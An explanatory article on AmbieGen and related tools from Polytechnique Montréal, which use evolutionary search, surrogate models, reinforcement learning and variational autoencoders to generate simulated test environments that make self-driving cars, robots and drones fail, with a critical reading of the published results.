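# AmbieGen: search-based testing of autonomous systems by Dmytro Humeniuk, Foutse Khomh and Giuliano Antoniol

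## Why autonomous systems are tested in simulation

AmbieGen is an open-source tool that generates virtual environments for testing autonomous systems: roads for self-driving cars, rooms with obstacles for mobile robots, and obstacle courses for drones. It searches for environments in which the system fails, so that engineers can find a weakness before it causes a physical car or robot to fail. This approach is called search-based software testing, in which an optimisation algorithm picks the tests.

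Three researchers at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school in Canada, created AmbieGen. Dmytro Humeniuk, the lead author throughout, began the work in a master's thesis and went on to a doctorate on testing autonomous robots, with a defence in March 2026 according to the school's notice *PhD thesis defense* (2026). Foutse Khomh supervised and co-wrote the work, and holds a research chair in trustworthy software according to the school's *Directory of Experts*. Giuliano Antoniol co-wrote the founding papers and retired in September 2022 after 17 years at the school, where Antoniol's research included search-based software engineering, according to the page *Giuliano (Giulio) Antoniol PhD Ing*.

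### From a model to a physical car

Engineers who follow the V-model, a standard development process that pairs design steps with test steps, test a lane-keeping assist system, software that steers a car to keep it in its lane, in simulation before putting it on a road. They start with model-in-the-loop testing, in which models of the controller and the car's hardware run in a simulated environment. In software-in-the-loop testing, the actual steering code replaces the model of the controller, while the car and the road stay virtual. Many teams then do hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real onboard computer is connected to a simulated car. After that, a complete car drives on a track, and later in traffic. A mistake in the steering logic wastes a few minutes of computing at the start of this sequence, but may wreck a prototype at the end. In *Soft-body Simulation and Procedural Generation*,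 Maul, Mueller and colleagues name low cost and early testing under full control as the main reasons why industry increasingly relies on simulation. Several of them work for a company that sells a simulator, but few engineers would dispute the point.

The Montréal group tested cars in the simulator BeamNG.tech, a research version of the driving game BeamNG.drive. Its physics engine models how each vehicle skids, grips and brakes, according to *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025). In each test scenario, the car must drive a two-lane road across a bare, flat field of grass from beginning to end, staying in the right-hand lane. One test takes 30 to 40 seconds, according to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024). A scenario is valid if the road stays on the map, does not cross itself and has no overly sharp turns.

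Two driving agents serve as the system under test, which the tests try to make fail. BeamNG.AI comes with the simulator and knows the whole road in advance, while Dave-2 is a neural network that steers from camera images. *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) reports that the organisers of a 2022 competition between test generators used BeamNG.AI in one experiment and Dave-2 in another. AmbieGen's founding paper, *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022), describes BeamNG.AI as a network that turns camera images into steering angles, but that description fits Dave-2. The error matters for interpreting the results because BeamNG.AI already has the road's geometry, so when it leaves its lane, the fault lies in how it controls the car, not in how it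 reads an image.

A test fails when more of the car leaves the lane than the out-of-bounds tolerance allows. At a tolerance of 0.5, for example, it fails once at least half of the car is outside the lane (*SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, 2023). *AmbieGen* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) uses a more lenient threshold, under which a test fails only when more than 85% of the car's area is outside. A car with 80% of its area outside still passes, so the failures in these experiments are large departures from the lane, and a stricter tolerance would produce more failures.

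### The argument for generating environments

Physical tests are expensive, and the most informative ones are dangerous. For example, finding out which bend makes a car run off the road requires letting the car run off the road. Simulation removes the danger but doesn't reduce the number of possible tests, which Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, describes as growing combinatorially with the states of the system and the conditions around it.

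The 2022 version of AmbieGen builds plain roads from segments. Each segment is either a straight of 5 to 50 metres or a left or right turn of 5 to 85 degrees in steps of five, which makes 80 options per segment. A road of only five segments then has about 3.3 billion versions, and running them all on one simulator at 30 seconds each would take more than 3,000 years. Many of those roads are invalid, but there are still far too many valid ones to test, and real traffic adds weather, pedestrians, signs and other cars. Humeniuk and colleagues point out that simulators come with no clear guidance on which scenarios to run, and that designing scenarios by hand is tedious.

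Engineers already had tools that search for hard cases automatically. Programs such as S-Taliro and Breach perform falsification, which means they look for input signals that make a model of the system break a stated requirement. This works well when the input is a handful of curves, such as the position of a throttle over time. But a camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 900 images in half a minute of driving, and each image has to look like a road and match the place where the car's earlier steering has brought it. A search that altered the images directly would mostly produce sequences that no camera could record. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, raises the same difficulty.

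The Montréal group generates the environment and leaves the sensor data to the simulator. A few numbers describe a road, and the simulator computes what the camera would record from the car's position. An engineer who finds a failure this way also gets a road to inspect and run again. The argument about sensor data is weaker for BeamNG.AI, which needs no camera, but it applies fully to Dave-2 and to the simulated robot in the 2022 paper, which navigates with a laser scanner.

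AmbieGen chooses among billions of possible environments by evolutionary search, a method that repeatedly selects, recombines and alters candidate solutions to raise their scores. Humeniuk's personal page describes a population of random test scenes from which the tool promotes those that reveal failures. In outline, the program generates about a hundred random roads and scores each with a fitness function, such as how far the car strays from the lane centre. It picks pairs of parents, favouring high scores, and joins the first part of one road to the last part of the other. It changes some of the offspring at random, perhaps by sharpening a bend or swapping two segments. Then it scores the new roads, keeps the best of old and new, and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. The program doesn't need an explanation of why a road is hard. The method does assume that hard roads resemble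 one another, so that a small change to a road that almost causes a failure has a fair chance of causing one. If failures were scattered without any pattern, random guessing would work as well. The search also needs thousands of scores, so AmbieGen gets them from a surrogate model, a simplified and fast substitute for the full simulation.

### Walking robots at ANYbotics

The best-documented industrial trial of this approach used Surrealist rather than AmbieGen. Surrealist, a tool by different authors, was originally made for drones and also applies evolutionary search to simulated obstacles. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics, in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*.

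In a three-month pilot, the team began with five hand-made scenes, including pairs of boxes, a corridor and an L-shaped corridor. In each scene, the robot had to walk to a goal ten metres away. Surrealist then moved, resized and rotated the obstacles, using a fitness function that gave higher scores to scenes in which the robot came close to hitting something. A run could end in success, a timeout or a safety stop, in which the robot's collision protection halted it. The team generated one set of tests against an experimental navigation algorithm, Exp-Nav-A, and ran a newer algorithm, Exp-Nav-B, on the same set. They then generated a new set against Exp-Nav-B.

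| Algorithm tested | Algorithm the tests were aimed at | Tests | Success | Safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp-Nav-A | Exp-Nav-A | 429 | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| Exp-Nav-B | Exp-Nav-A | 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| Exp-Nav-B | Exp-Nav-B | 422 | 68.3% | 11.1% |

The older algorithm struggled in gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. It either kept going until the safety layer stopped it, or stayed out and ran out of time looking for another route. The newer algorithm avoided most of the safety stops, but other failures were no less common, at 21.1% of runs compared with 17.5% for the older one.

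The comparison on the shared tests is biased against Exp-Nav-A, because the search shaped those tests to make it fail. Running each algorithm on its own tests is fairer, and the newer one still leads, 68.3% to 40.3%. However, the pilot had no control set of randomly altered scenes, so how much the search contributed is unknown.

ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its released navigation software and four candidates for the next version. Those results are confidential, so Khatiri and colleagues instead published a survey of eight engineers at the company, three of whom had used the tool. All eight rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. They were less positive about its speed, and half called it comparable to their existing methods, with automation as the main benefit.

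### Simulated failures and real ones

A car that slides off a simulated road might stay on a real one, and vice versa. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, lists friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the things that simulators reproduce imperfectly. Researchers call the resulting difference in behaviour the simulation-to-reality gap. The AmbieGen papers of 2022 and 2023 do not measure this gap because all their car and robot failures happened in simulators. The 2023 paper leaves the question of whether failures transfer to the real world for further research. A later study of robot arms, *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024), includes a check on real images.

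Half of the engineers at ANYbotics reported marginal concern about the gap between simulation and reality, and half reported none. One wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist". These are opinions, and Khatiri and colleagues do not report how many simulated failures the physical robot repeated. Their account also partly contradicts the engineer's claim, because field tests of the released software found two new types of failure, and the team had Surrealist build tests for them only afterwards.

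The best reply accepts the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers use simulated failures to decide where to look, then run physical tests to check whether the problem is real. ANYbotics tests on hardware after simulation, and 71% of the surveyed engineers found the generated tests very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first. The US Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on testing autonomous military systems during development, likewise combines extensive simulation with live testing. This reply works for false alarms, which take up some time on a test track. It is weaker for failures that the simulator cannot produce, such as a car skidding on wet leaves when the simulated road is always dry.

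### Repeat runs that disagree

A simulated test can pass on one run and fail on the next, even though fixing the seed for the simulator's random numbers should make the result repeatable. Engineers call such a test flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a recent experiment with CARLA, another driving simulator, in which a third of the driving scenarios were potentially flaky because of unintended randomness in the simulator. The proportion may be higher or lower for BeamNG.tech. Results can also differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reviews studies in which failures from one simulator did not recur in another, and lists simulator bugs and poor synchronisation with the testing software among the possible causes.

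One remedy is to repeat every failing test and report how often it fails. Humeniuk and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments 30 times each, which evens out randomness in the search but does not show whether the car fails on a particular road every time. Another remedy is to use an ensemble, which runs each test in several simulators so that no verdict depends on just one. This takes more computing, and a rule that all simulators must agree would discard a real failure that only one of them models properly.

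Some of this variation comes from the tested system itself. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that makes partly random decisions, so identical tests produce different behaviour even in a repeatable simulator. If a lane-keeping system leaves the road on one run in five because of its own randomness, that is a real defect, and discarding the test as flaky would hide it.

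### Failure counts and failure rates

AmbieGen searches for roads that are likely to make the car fail, so the roads it tries don't represent the ones people drive on. If it finds 14 failures in two hours, that count doesn't measure how dangerous the car is. The ANYbotics results show how much success rates can vary with the tests, even when the algorithm stays the same. Exp-Nav-B succeeded in 69.2% of the tests generated from one scene with two offset boxes, and in 89.8% when the search started again from the same scene.

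In their review of earlier tools, Humeniuk and colleagues distinguish statistical model checking from falsification. Statistical model checking runs many simulations to compute the probability, with a confidence interval, that a system meets its requirement. Falsification searches for the worst behaviour it can find. AmbieGen uses falsification, which is arguably more useful to a developer fixing a bug, since a failing road helps more than a percentage. One valid road on which the car reliably leaves its lane disproves the claim that it always stays inside. The number of failures found is also useful for comparing two test generators, given the same car, time and tolerance.

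None of that yields a failure rate. To estimate one, engineers would have to randomly sample scenarios in the proportions in which the car will encounter them. About 3,000 runs without a failure would support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a thousand for scenarios of that kind. At 35 seconds a run, this would take a manageable 29 hours or so. Finding out the proportions is much harder, and evolutionary search does not help with it.

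## How AmbieGen generates test environments

AmbieGen stores every test scenario as a table of numbers, so one search program can handle roads, rooms and heating schedules. In the 2022 version by Humeniuk and colleagues, each column stands for one part of the environment and each row for one property of that part. The columns of a road are its segments, as in this example of theirs:

| Property | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Segment 5 |
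|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | straight | right turn | right turn | left turn | straight |
| Length of straight | 15 m | – | – | – | 5 m |
| Turn angle | 0° | 60° | 60° | 75° | 0° |

To test a new kind of system, a developer lists the properties and their permitted ranges, then writes code to turn the table into an environment and score the result. AmbieGen supplies the rest of the search.

### Turning the table into a road

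*AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022) explains that the program starts with a line at the centre of the map, as long as the road is wide. It slides the line forward 15 metres for the opening straight, rotates it 60 degrees clockwise for the next segment, and continues through the table. The line's successive positions give a series of points, and a smooth curve through them forms the road. The example road bends 120 degrees to the right, then 75 degrees to the left, and ends on a heading 45 degrees to the right of its starting direction.

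AmbieGen represents a road as a table in which each column describes one segment, and it creates new roads by recombining columns. This is simpler than the method used by AsFault, an earlier road generator, which stores each segment as a line of points and has to try again whenever recombined pieces do not fit together. In AmbieGen, any sequence of segments can at least be drawn and scored. An invalid road gets a deviation score of zero, so it seldom survives the next round of selection.

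AmbieGen generates its starting roads at random. Roads made only of straight segments hardly ever cause a failure, so the program can choose segment types with a Markov chain, in which the probability of each type depends on the previous segment. If a straight segment is unlikely to follow another, the starting population will contain few of these roads.

The program chooses each parent by picking two roads at random and taking the better one. It then cuts two parents after the same number of segments and swaps their tails, which is called one-point crossover. Suppose the example road is paired with a road made of a 30-degree left turn, a 40-metre straight, an 85-degree right turn and a 20-metre straight, and both are cut after two segments. One child gets the first two segments of the example road (straight 15 m, right 60°) followed by the last two of the other road (right 85°, straight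 20 m). The other child gets the remaining segments.

AmbieGen then applies mutation at a rate of 0.4. Humeniuk and colleagues chose this high rate because the search reached good solutions faster with it. A mutation can swap two columns, shuffle several, or change a single value, such as the angle of one bend. Finally, the program pools parents and children and keeps the best.

### Scoring for deviation and novelty

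Two scores determine which test environments are best. F1 measures how far the system's behaviour departs from what its developers expect. On a road, it is the car's largest distance from the lane centre. In a room, it is the length of the robot's route to the goal, on the assumption that a longer route involves more turns and more chances to go wrong.

Searching on F1 alone tends to produce many near-copies of one hard scenario, so Humeniuk and colleagues added F2, which rewards novelty. F2 is the Jaccard distance between a scenario A and a reference scenario B:

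F2 = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For roads, |A ∩ B| is the number of segments the two roads share, and |A ∪ B| is the number of distinct segments across both. If a mutation changes the left turn in the example road from 75 to 20 degrees, the old and new roads share four of six distinct segments, so F2 = 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. The crossover child described above shares two of seven with the example road, so F2 = 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. An exact copy scores 0. If the program applies the formula literally, a road with the same segments in a different order also scores 0, even though reordering the bends can change the road's shape completely.

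The reference scenario changes from paper to paper. In the main 2022 experiments it is the road's parent, which rewards large changes from one generation to the next. However, a child can differ greatly from its parent and still duplicate another road in the population. For the 2022 competition, Humeniuk and colleagues suggest using the road with the highest F1 as the reference. Their printed formula for F2 gives the shared fraction, which measures similarity rather than distance. This works if the program minimises F2, but maximising it would favour copies. In the 2023 version, they average a scenario's novelty against the five scenarios with the highest F1, which makes it harder for a near-copy of any of them to get a high novelty score.

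AmbieGen uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that pursues several objectives at once and keeps F1 and F2 as separate scores. Adding them would require someone to decide how many metres of deviation a given amount of novelty is worth. One road dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Suppose road P has F1 = 12 and F2 = 0.2, Q has 9 and 0.7, and R has 8 and 0.6. Q dominates R, but neither P nor Q dominates the other, so the algorithm ranks both above R. When it has to choose among roads that do not dominate one another, it favours those whose scores lie far from their neighbours'.

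At the end of a run, the roads that no other road dominates become the tests. The 2022 experiments produced about seven of these on average. A novel road can still be easy, so the developer also sets a minimum for F1.

### Surrogate models for the car, robot and thermostat

A full simulation can take up to several minutes, so AmbieGen computes F1 with a different surrogate model for each kind of system.

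The surrogate car is a point moving at speed v in direction θ, so its position changes by v cos θ and v sin θ per unit of time. Near the centre line of the road, it goes straight and speeds up slightly. If it strays more than a set distance from the line, it slows down and turns back at a rate of arctan(k/v), where k is a constant, so it turns more sharply at lower speeds. This steering rule is based on the Stanley controller, a method for keeping a vehicle on a path. The model leaves out mass and tyres, and the car cannot skid. The car reacts only to its present distance from the line, whereas BeamNG.AI plans its route in advance.

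Humeniuk and colleagues tuned the surrogate model by recording the simulated car on a set of roads and adjusting four parameters to bring the surrogate's path as close as possible to the recorded one. They measured closeness by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. Their best average was 13.74. They give no unit, but the map is in metres, and 13.74 metres is several times the width of an ordinary lane. Some of that error may arise because the recording stops when the simulated car leaves its lane, while the surrogate drives on to the end.

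The surrogate cannot reliably predict whether a car will leave its lane on a particular road. The search can still work if roads that are hard for the surrogate tend to be hard in the simulator too. An average distance between paths does not measure this tendency, so the evidence for it has to come from the failures that the chosen roads later cause.

For the robot, the surrogate is A*, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest route across a known map. The room measures 50 by 50 metres and contains 50 walls, each 5 to 15 metres long. The shortest route was 78.76 metres in one random room and 202.36 metres in one evolved room. The simulated robot also starts with an A* route, but then steers around obstacles using a laser with a range of ten metres. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, it would need more than four minutes to drive the longer route.

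The thermostat case uses measurements taken in a real room between December 2019 and May 2020. The team found seven patterns of heating and cooling in the data and fitted exponential curves to them, because a room's temperature changes quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves matched the measurements to within about 0.5 °C on average. A scenario is a schedule that gives each period a target temperature and one of the seven patterns. F1 is the root-mean-square difference between the scheduled and modelled temperatures.

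The saving in time is large:

| System | Surrogate model | Scenarios scored per run | Average time with NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | fitted curves | 50,000 | 124 seconds |
| Robot | A* route | 20,000 | 2,395 seconds |
| Car | moving point | 100,000 | 1,381 seconds |

A single-objective version, which uses only F1, took 1,522 seconds for the car. Both versions score a road in about 15 milliseconds. Simulating 100,000 roads in the full simulator, at 30 seconds each, would take almost 35 days.

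### Scores compared with random search

Humeniuk and colleagues first compared the highest F1 that each method found with the same number of scores, averaged over the 30 runs:

| System and measure | Random search | F1 only | F1 and F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, temperature gap (°C) | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot, route length (m) | 158.89 | 278.2 | 251.6 |
| Car, distance from lane centre | 9 | 16 | 17 |

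The AmbieGen paper describes the evolved scenarios as 40% to 50% fitter than the random ones, but it understates the improvement because it divides each gain by the evolutionary search's own score. Measured relative to the random score, as is usual, the robot's route grew by 75% with F1 only and by 58% with both objectives.

These gains were measured on the surrogate, though, and a higher score does not always mean a new failure. The thermostat should stay within 1 °C of its schedule. Random search was enough to violate this requirement, with an average best deviation of 1.6 °C, and the evolutionary search found worse violations. The team also had no fuller thermostat simulation to check the results in.

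Adding novelty as an objective reduced scenario quality in the robot case. The single-objective search found routes about 10% longer, a statistically significant difference, which contradicts the abstract's statement that the two versions find scenarios of the same quality. The difference was not significant for the thermostat and the car.

In return, the two-objective search produced more varied scenarios in all three cases. The effect was large for the thermostat and the robot and medium for the car. The comparison somewhat favours the two-objective version, because it measures variety with the same Jaccard formula that this version optimises. It also compares the other search's ten highest-scoring scenarios with a set that NSGA-II picked partly for novelty. Even so, a developer who wants several different failures to study has good reason to accept slightly shorter routes.

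### Failures found in two hours

Checking whether the chosen scenarios cause failures in the full simulator is the stronger test. For the robot, AmbieGen had two hours to generate rooms, and the team then ran them in the Player/Stage simulator. The robot got stuck before reaching its goal in 9 rooms on average, compared with 2 for random search. Every AmbieGen run found more failures than every random search run.

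For the car, the team also compared AmbieGen with Frenetic, which had the best results in a 2021 competition between test generators. Each tool had two hours in total to generate and simulate roads. The averages below come from Humeniuk and colleagues, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Method | Roads generated | Invalid | Valid | Failures | Failures per 100 valid roads |
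|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 150 | 12 | 138 | 14 | 10 |
| Frenetic | 190 | 54 | 136 | 14 | 10 |
| Random search | 87 | 21 | 65 | 8 | 12 |

AmbieGen and Frenetic showed no significant difference in the number of failures they revealed (p = 0.917), although the abstract states that AmbieGen outperforms the available baselines in revealing faults in every case study. AmbieGen did generate a smaller share of invalid roads, 8% against 28% for Frenetic. But the competition software rejects invalid roads before simulating them, so they took little time, and both tools tested about the same number of valid roads.

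The abstract also lists the diversity of the failures among AmbieGen's advantages. On roads, the differences in failure diversity between AmbieGen, Frenetic and random search were far from significant. The novelty objective made the generated scenarios more varied, but there is no sign that the car failed in more varied ways on AmbieGen's roads than on those from Frenetic or random search.

AmbieGen found significantly more failures than random search, but a slightly smaller share of its valid roads caused one. This is probably due to how the team set up the random search. It scored 5,090 random roads with the surrogate and sent only the best one to the simulator, while AmbieGen sent about seven roads after a similar number of scores. AmbieGen's lead therefore seems to come from testing twice as many roads, not from finding harder ones. A random search that submitted its best seven roads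 each time would have been a stronger baseline. (The 2023 paper by Humeniuk and colleagues gives the random search 9 failures instead of 8, which would put its failure rate further above AmbieGen's.) The robot results don't include the number of rooms tested, so it is unclear whether the same thing happened there.

The team also ran NSGA-II with the full simulator instead of the surrogate, and this search found fewer failures than any other method, including random search. The settings explain much of this result. With the surrogate, AmbieGen used a population of 100 roads and produced 25 offspring in each of 200 generations, so it scored 5,100 roads per search, and it repeated the search throughout the two hours. The full-simulator search used AsFault's settings, with a population of 25 and four offspring per generation. Each simulation took 30 to 40 seconds, so the search could run only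 about 180 to 240 in two hours, which left little time for the population to evolve.

This is good evidence for using a surrogate when time is short. It also suggests that the crude car model can pick out difficult roads, since even random roads caused more failures when the surrogate chose among them. It is weaker evidence for using a surrogate in longer campaigns. A team with a week of computing time might do better with the full simulator, which can reveal failures that the surrogate does not model, such as skids.

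### The 2023 framework and its users

In 2023, Humeniuk and colleagues released AmbieGen as a modular framework under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Separate modules create the starting population, perform crossover and mutation, and score the scenarios, so a researcher can replace one and keep the others. Pymoo, an open-source Python library, provides the search algorithms. The release covers roads and robot rooms but not the thermostat. Users set the population size and other parameters in a configuration file, and a script compares the results of different algorithms. Adding a new system still takes a fair amount of work because the user has to implement every module.

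The current Python package installs with a single command. Humeniuk and colleagues list mobile robots and lane-keeping systems as the supported domains in its documentation, although their sample command on the download page runs a tester for drones. AmbieGen's *API Reference* describes a generator that converts and validates scenarios and an executor that scores them and records each test, a division of labour close to that of 2022.

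Bobe, Ipate and Niculescu (2023) used AmbieGen's roads to test a different machine, the E-puck, a small two-wheeled teaching robot. In *Modelling and Search-Based Testing of Robot Controllers Using Enzymatic Numerical P Systems*, they compared two lane-keeping controllers. They picked generated roads that differed in the number and angle of their bends, scaled them down and loaded them into the robot simulator Webots. The original controller adds a steering correction to the robot's cruising speed, so in a tight bend the robot keeps moving forward and leaves the road. The improved controller multiplies the two, so the robot turns on the spot until its sensors are clear. The original failed on most roads with bends, while the improved one reached the end. Bobe and colleagues give no overall failure counts, and they chose the roads by shape. The trial therefore shows that AmbieGen's roads can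 distinguish a weak controller from a better one, but it does not test the search.

Two researchers at Åbo Akademi University in Finland reused the surrogate car instead of the roads. In *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, they use it as the system under test, which fails if it strays more than 4.40 units from the road. They chose that limit to make the problem hard. With 300 tests per attempt, uniform random search found a failure in fewer than one in five attempts. The model runs without a driving simulator, so it suits comparing search methods over many repetitions.

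## Later tools that combine search with machine learning

AmbieGen starts every search from random scenarios. When the search ends, it keeps the tests but nothing that would make the next search quicker. Humeniuk's later tools use a neural network to store what earlier trials revealed, then reuse that knowledge. Humeniuk's doctoral thesis, listed by Polytechnique Montréal for 2026, is titled *Operational Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Testing and Enhancement of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. In machine learning, distillation usually means training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one has learned, and the term loosely fits these tools. In each tool, the trained network takes over a different part of the method: the starting population, the encoding of scenarios, the system under test, or a second car on the road.

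### Seeding the search with hard roads

RIGAA changes only where the search starts. In *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to build roads one segment at a time. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards those that bring higher rewards.

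Before each choice, the agent receives the current scenario table, which has room for 30 segments. The first column starts with random values and the others start with zeros. Each action fills the next column with a type, a length and an angle, chosen from 3 × 25 × 35 = 2,625 combinations. The attempt ends when the table is full or the road becomes invalid.

The agent loses 50 points for an invalid road. For a valid one, the reward is the surrogate car's largest deviation from the road, plus the change in that deviation since the previous segment. If the deviation exceeds 5, the agent receives it again as a bonus. It also gets one point for a length or angle it has not used before. For example, if a bend with a new angle raises the deviation from 4 to 6, the agent gets 6 + 2 + 6 + 1 = 15 points. Humeniuk and colleagues trained a second agent in the same way to place walls in a maze for a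 simulated four-legged robot, with route length in place of deviation.

Training took 2.5 million steps for roads and 500,000 for mazes. Training the road agent with the full simulator instead of the surrogate would have taken about 2.4 years. The trained agent builds a road in about a tenth of a second and can be reused in later searches without retraining. The degree to which training encouraged unusual actions had to be tuned, because the agent kept producing similar scenarios without any encouragement and sometimes did no better than random generation with too much.

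The agent's roads were also hard in BeamNG.tech. At the worst point of each run, 66% of the car's area was outside the lane on average, compared with 35% on random roads. This suggests, more directly than the 2022 experiments did, that roads that are hard for a surrogate tend to be hard in the full simulator. However, the agent's roads were less varied than random ones, with an average diversity of 0.839 compared with 0.959.

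RIGAA takes 40% of its starting population from the agent and generates the rest randomly, then runs NSGA-II as before. Humeniuk and colleagues tried shares from 20% to 100% and found hardly any difference, so they chose 40% based on general advice in the literature. A few good seeds may be enough because selection spreads them quickly.

They then gave each tool two hours with BeamNG.AI and counted failures at the lenient 85% tolerance:

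| Tool | Failures | Diversity of failures |
|---|---|---|
| RIGAA | 25.7 | 26.2 |
| AmbieGen | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| Frenetic | 14.0 | 27.1 |

RIGAA's lead over AmbieGen is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the differences in diversity are not. Both tools scored roads in the full simulator and differed only in their starting roads, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeding. It doesn't show that evolution made good use of the seeds, because about 20 of the 50 roads in the starting population came from the agent and were simulated unchanged, and some of the five extra failures may be those roads.

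The AmbieGen figure also supports the view that poor settings limited the full-simulator search in 2022. With about twice the population size and number of offspring, the same kind of search now beats Frenetic, which found 14 failures in both studies.

For the four-legged robot, the score was the inverse of the share of waypoints it reached. RIGAA's mazes scored about 18% higher than those from a randomly started search. This difference was significant too, but the effect was small.

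### Searching in a latent space

In the original encoding, joining parts of two good roads can produce an invalid one. AmbieGenVAE addresses this by changing the representation. Humeniuk and Khomh entered it in a 2024 competition, where it came second, according to Humeniuk. The group later developed the approach for both roads and drone courses, and the details below come from that version.

The VAE in the name stands for variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts, as *Using a Variational Autoencoder to Learn Valid Search Spaces* (2023) explains. An encoder turns each example into a short list of numbers, its position in the latent space, and a decoder turns the list back into an example. A variational autoencoder maps each example to a small cloud of positions instead of a single point. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

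loss = reconstruction error + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

In this formula, x is a scenario, z is its latent position, and q(z|x) is the distribution over latent positions that the encoder assigns to it. The first term penalises differences between the decoded scenario and the original. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) departs from a standard normal distribution. It pulls the distributions for different scenarios towards the centre of the latent space, where they overlap, so a point between two known scenarios usually decodes to a sensible scenario.

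To collect examples of hard scenarios, the group first ran 50 short evolutionary searches and kept the final 200 scenarios of each, 10,000 in all. The searches scored roads by their sharpest bend within the permitted limit and drone courses by the length of a planned path around the obstacles, both of which are very quick to compute. The group then trained one autoencoder on the roads and another on the drone courses. A road consists of 17 curvature values and a drone course of 19 numbers, which give the count of obstacles and the position, size and rotation of up to three.

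The main search needs only the decoder:

1. Draw random latent positions from the normal distribution.
2. Decode each into a scenario and run it in the full simulator.
3. Score it by how far the car left its lane or how close the drone came to an obstacle.
4. Recombine and mutate the latent positions of the best scenarios, then repeat from step 2.

Recombination may work better in the latent space because the decoder was trained on hard scenarios that mostly obey the rules. Suppose one drone course has a narrow gap to the left of the flight path and another has one to the right. Swapping an obstacle between them could make two boxes overlap, which is invalid, or open up a wide, easy route. The point midway between them in the latent space is more likely to decode to another course with a narrow gap. This isn't guaranteed, and a badly trained decoder would make the search harder because a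 small move could change the scenario unpredictably.

The latent vector has as many dimensions as the original encoding, so any benefit comes from how the autoencoder arranges the scenarios, not from a smaller search space. Searching the latent space found 3 to 4.5 times as many diverse failures as searching the original encoding. This gain matters most for drones, because one simulated flight takes four to five minutes, so a two-hour budget allows at most 30 flights.

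Part of this gain probably comes from the training data. The decoder has already learned patterns such as tight bends and long detours from 10,000 scenarios, whereas an ordinary search starts without any examples. This training can also make the search miss some failures. A drone might fail in a layout where its path planner finds a short, simple route, but the training data will include few such layouts, so the decoder will rarely produce one.

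SINVAD, the tool in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, had already searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder to keep its test images for image classifiers realistic. The Montréal group applied the idea to whole environments and chose training examples that were hard as well as valid.

### Retraining a robot arm on its failures

A failing scenario can also serve as training data for the system under test. Humeniuk and Khomh tried this in the 2024 robot-arm study with Houssem Ben Braiek and Thomas Reid of the Montreal company Sycodal. They call the method MARTENS.

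The arm moves three cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. A camera above the belt takes a picture, and a neural network estimates the centre and rotation of each box. In one case the arm lifts the boxes by suction, and in the other it grips smaller boxes between two fingers. Humeniuk and colleagues trained a network for each case on 1,200 simulated images of random scenes. Both networks reached a mean average precision of 0.98 on simulated images. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network finds every box and outlines it accurately.

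Ten numbers define a scene: two coordinates and a rotation for each box, plus the brightness of the light. The fitness function adds the network's largest position error to its largest rotation error, with one centimetre counting as much as one degree. The search uses no surrogate this time because a model without images could not reveal what the network gets wrong. Each scene takes about five minutes to simulate in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's photorealistic simulator. A run fails if a box ends up more than 5 degrees askew or more than half its own size away from its target. In a near-failure, the arm completes the task even though the network's estimate is off by more than 5 degrees or one centimetre.

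The totals cover five searches of about 220 scenes for each method:

| Gripper | Method | Scenes | Failures | Near-failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | Random | 1,093 | 532 | 26 |
| Suction | Evolutionary | 1,082 | 794 | 45 |
| Fingers | Random | 1,100 | 27 | 33 |
| Fingers | Evolutionary | 1,084 | 34 | 112 |

With a suction gripper, the evolutionary search found 49% more failures than random generation. With a finger gripper, Humeniuk and colleagues report 26% more, but the difference is only seven failures in over a thousand scenes and could easily be chance. The search also found more than three times as many near-failures as random generation with the finger gripper, which makes sense because its fitness function rewards vision errors rather than dropped boxes. In 40 of the 61 failures with this gripper, the network's estimate was acceptable and the failure had another cause.

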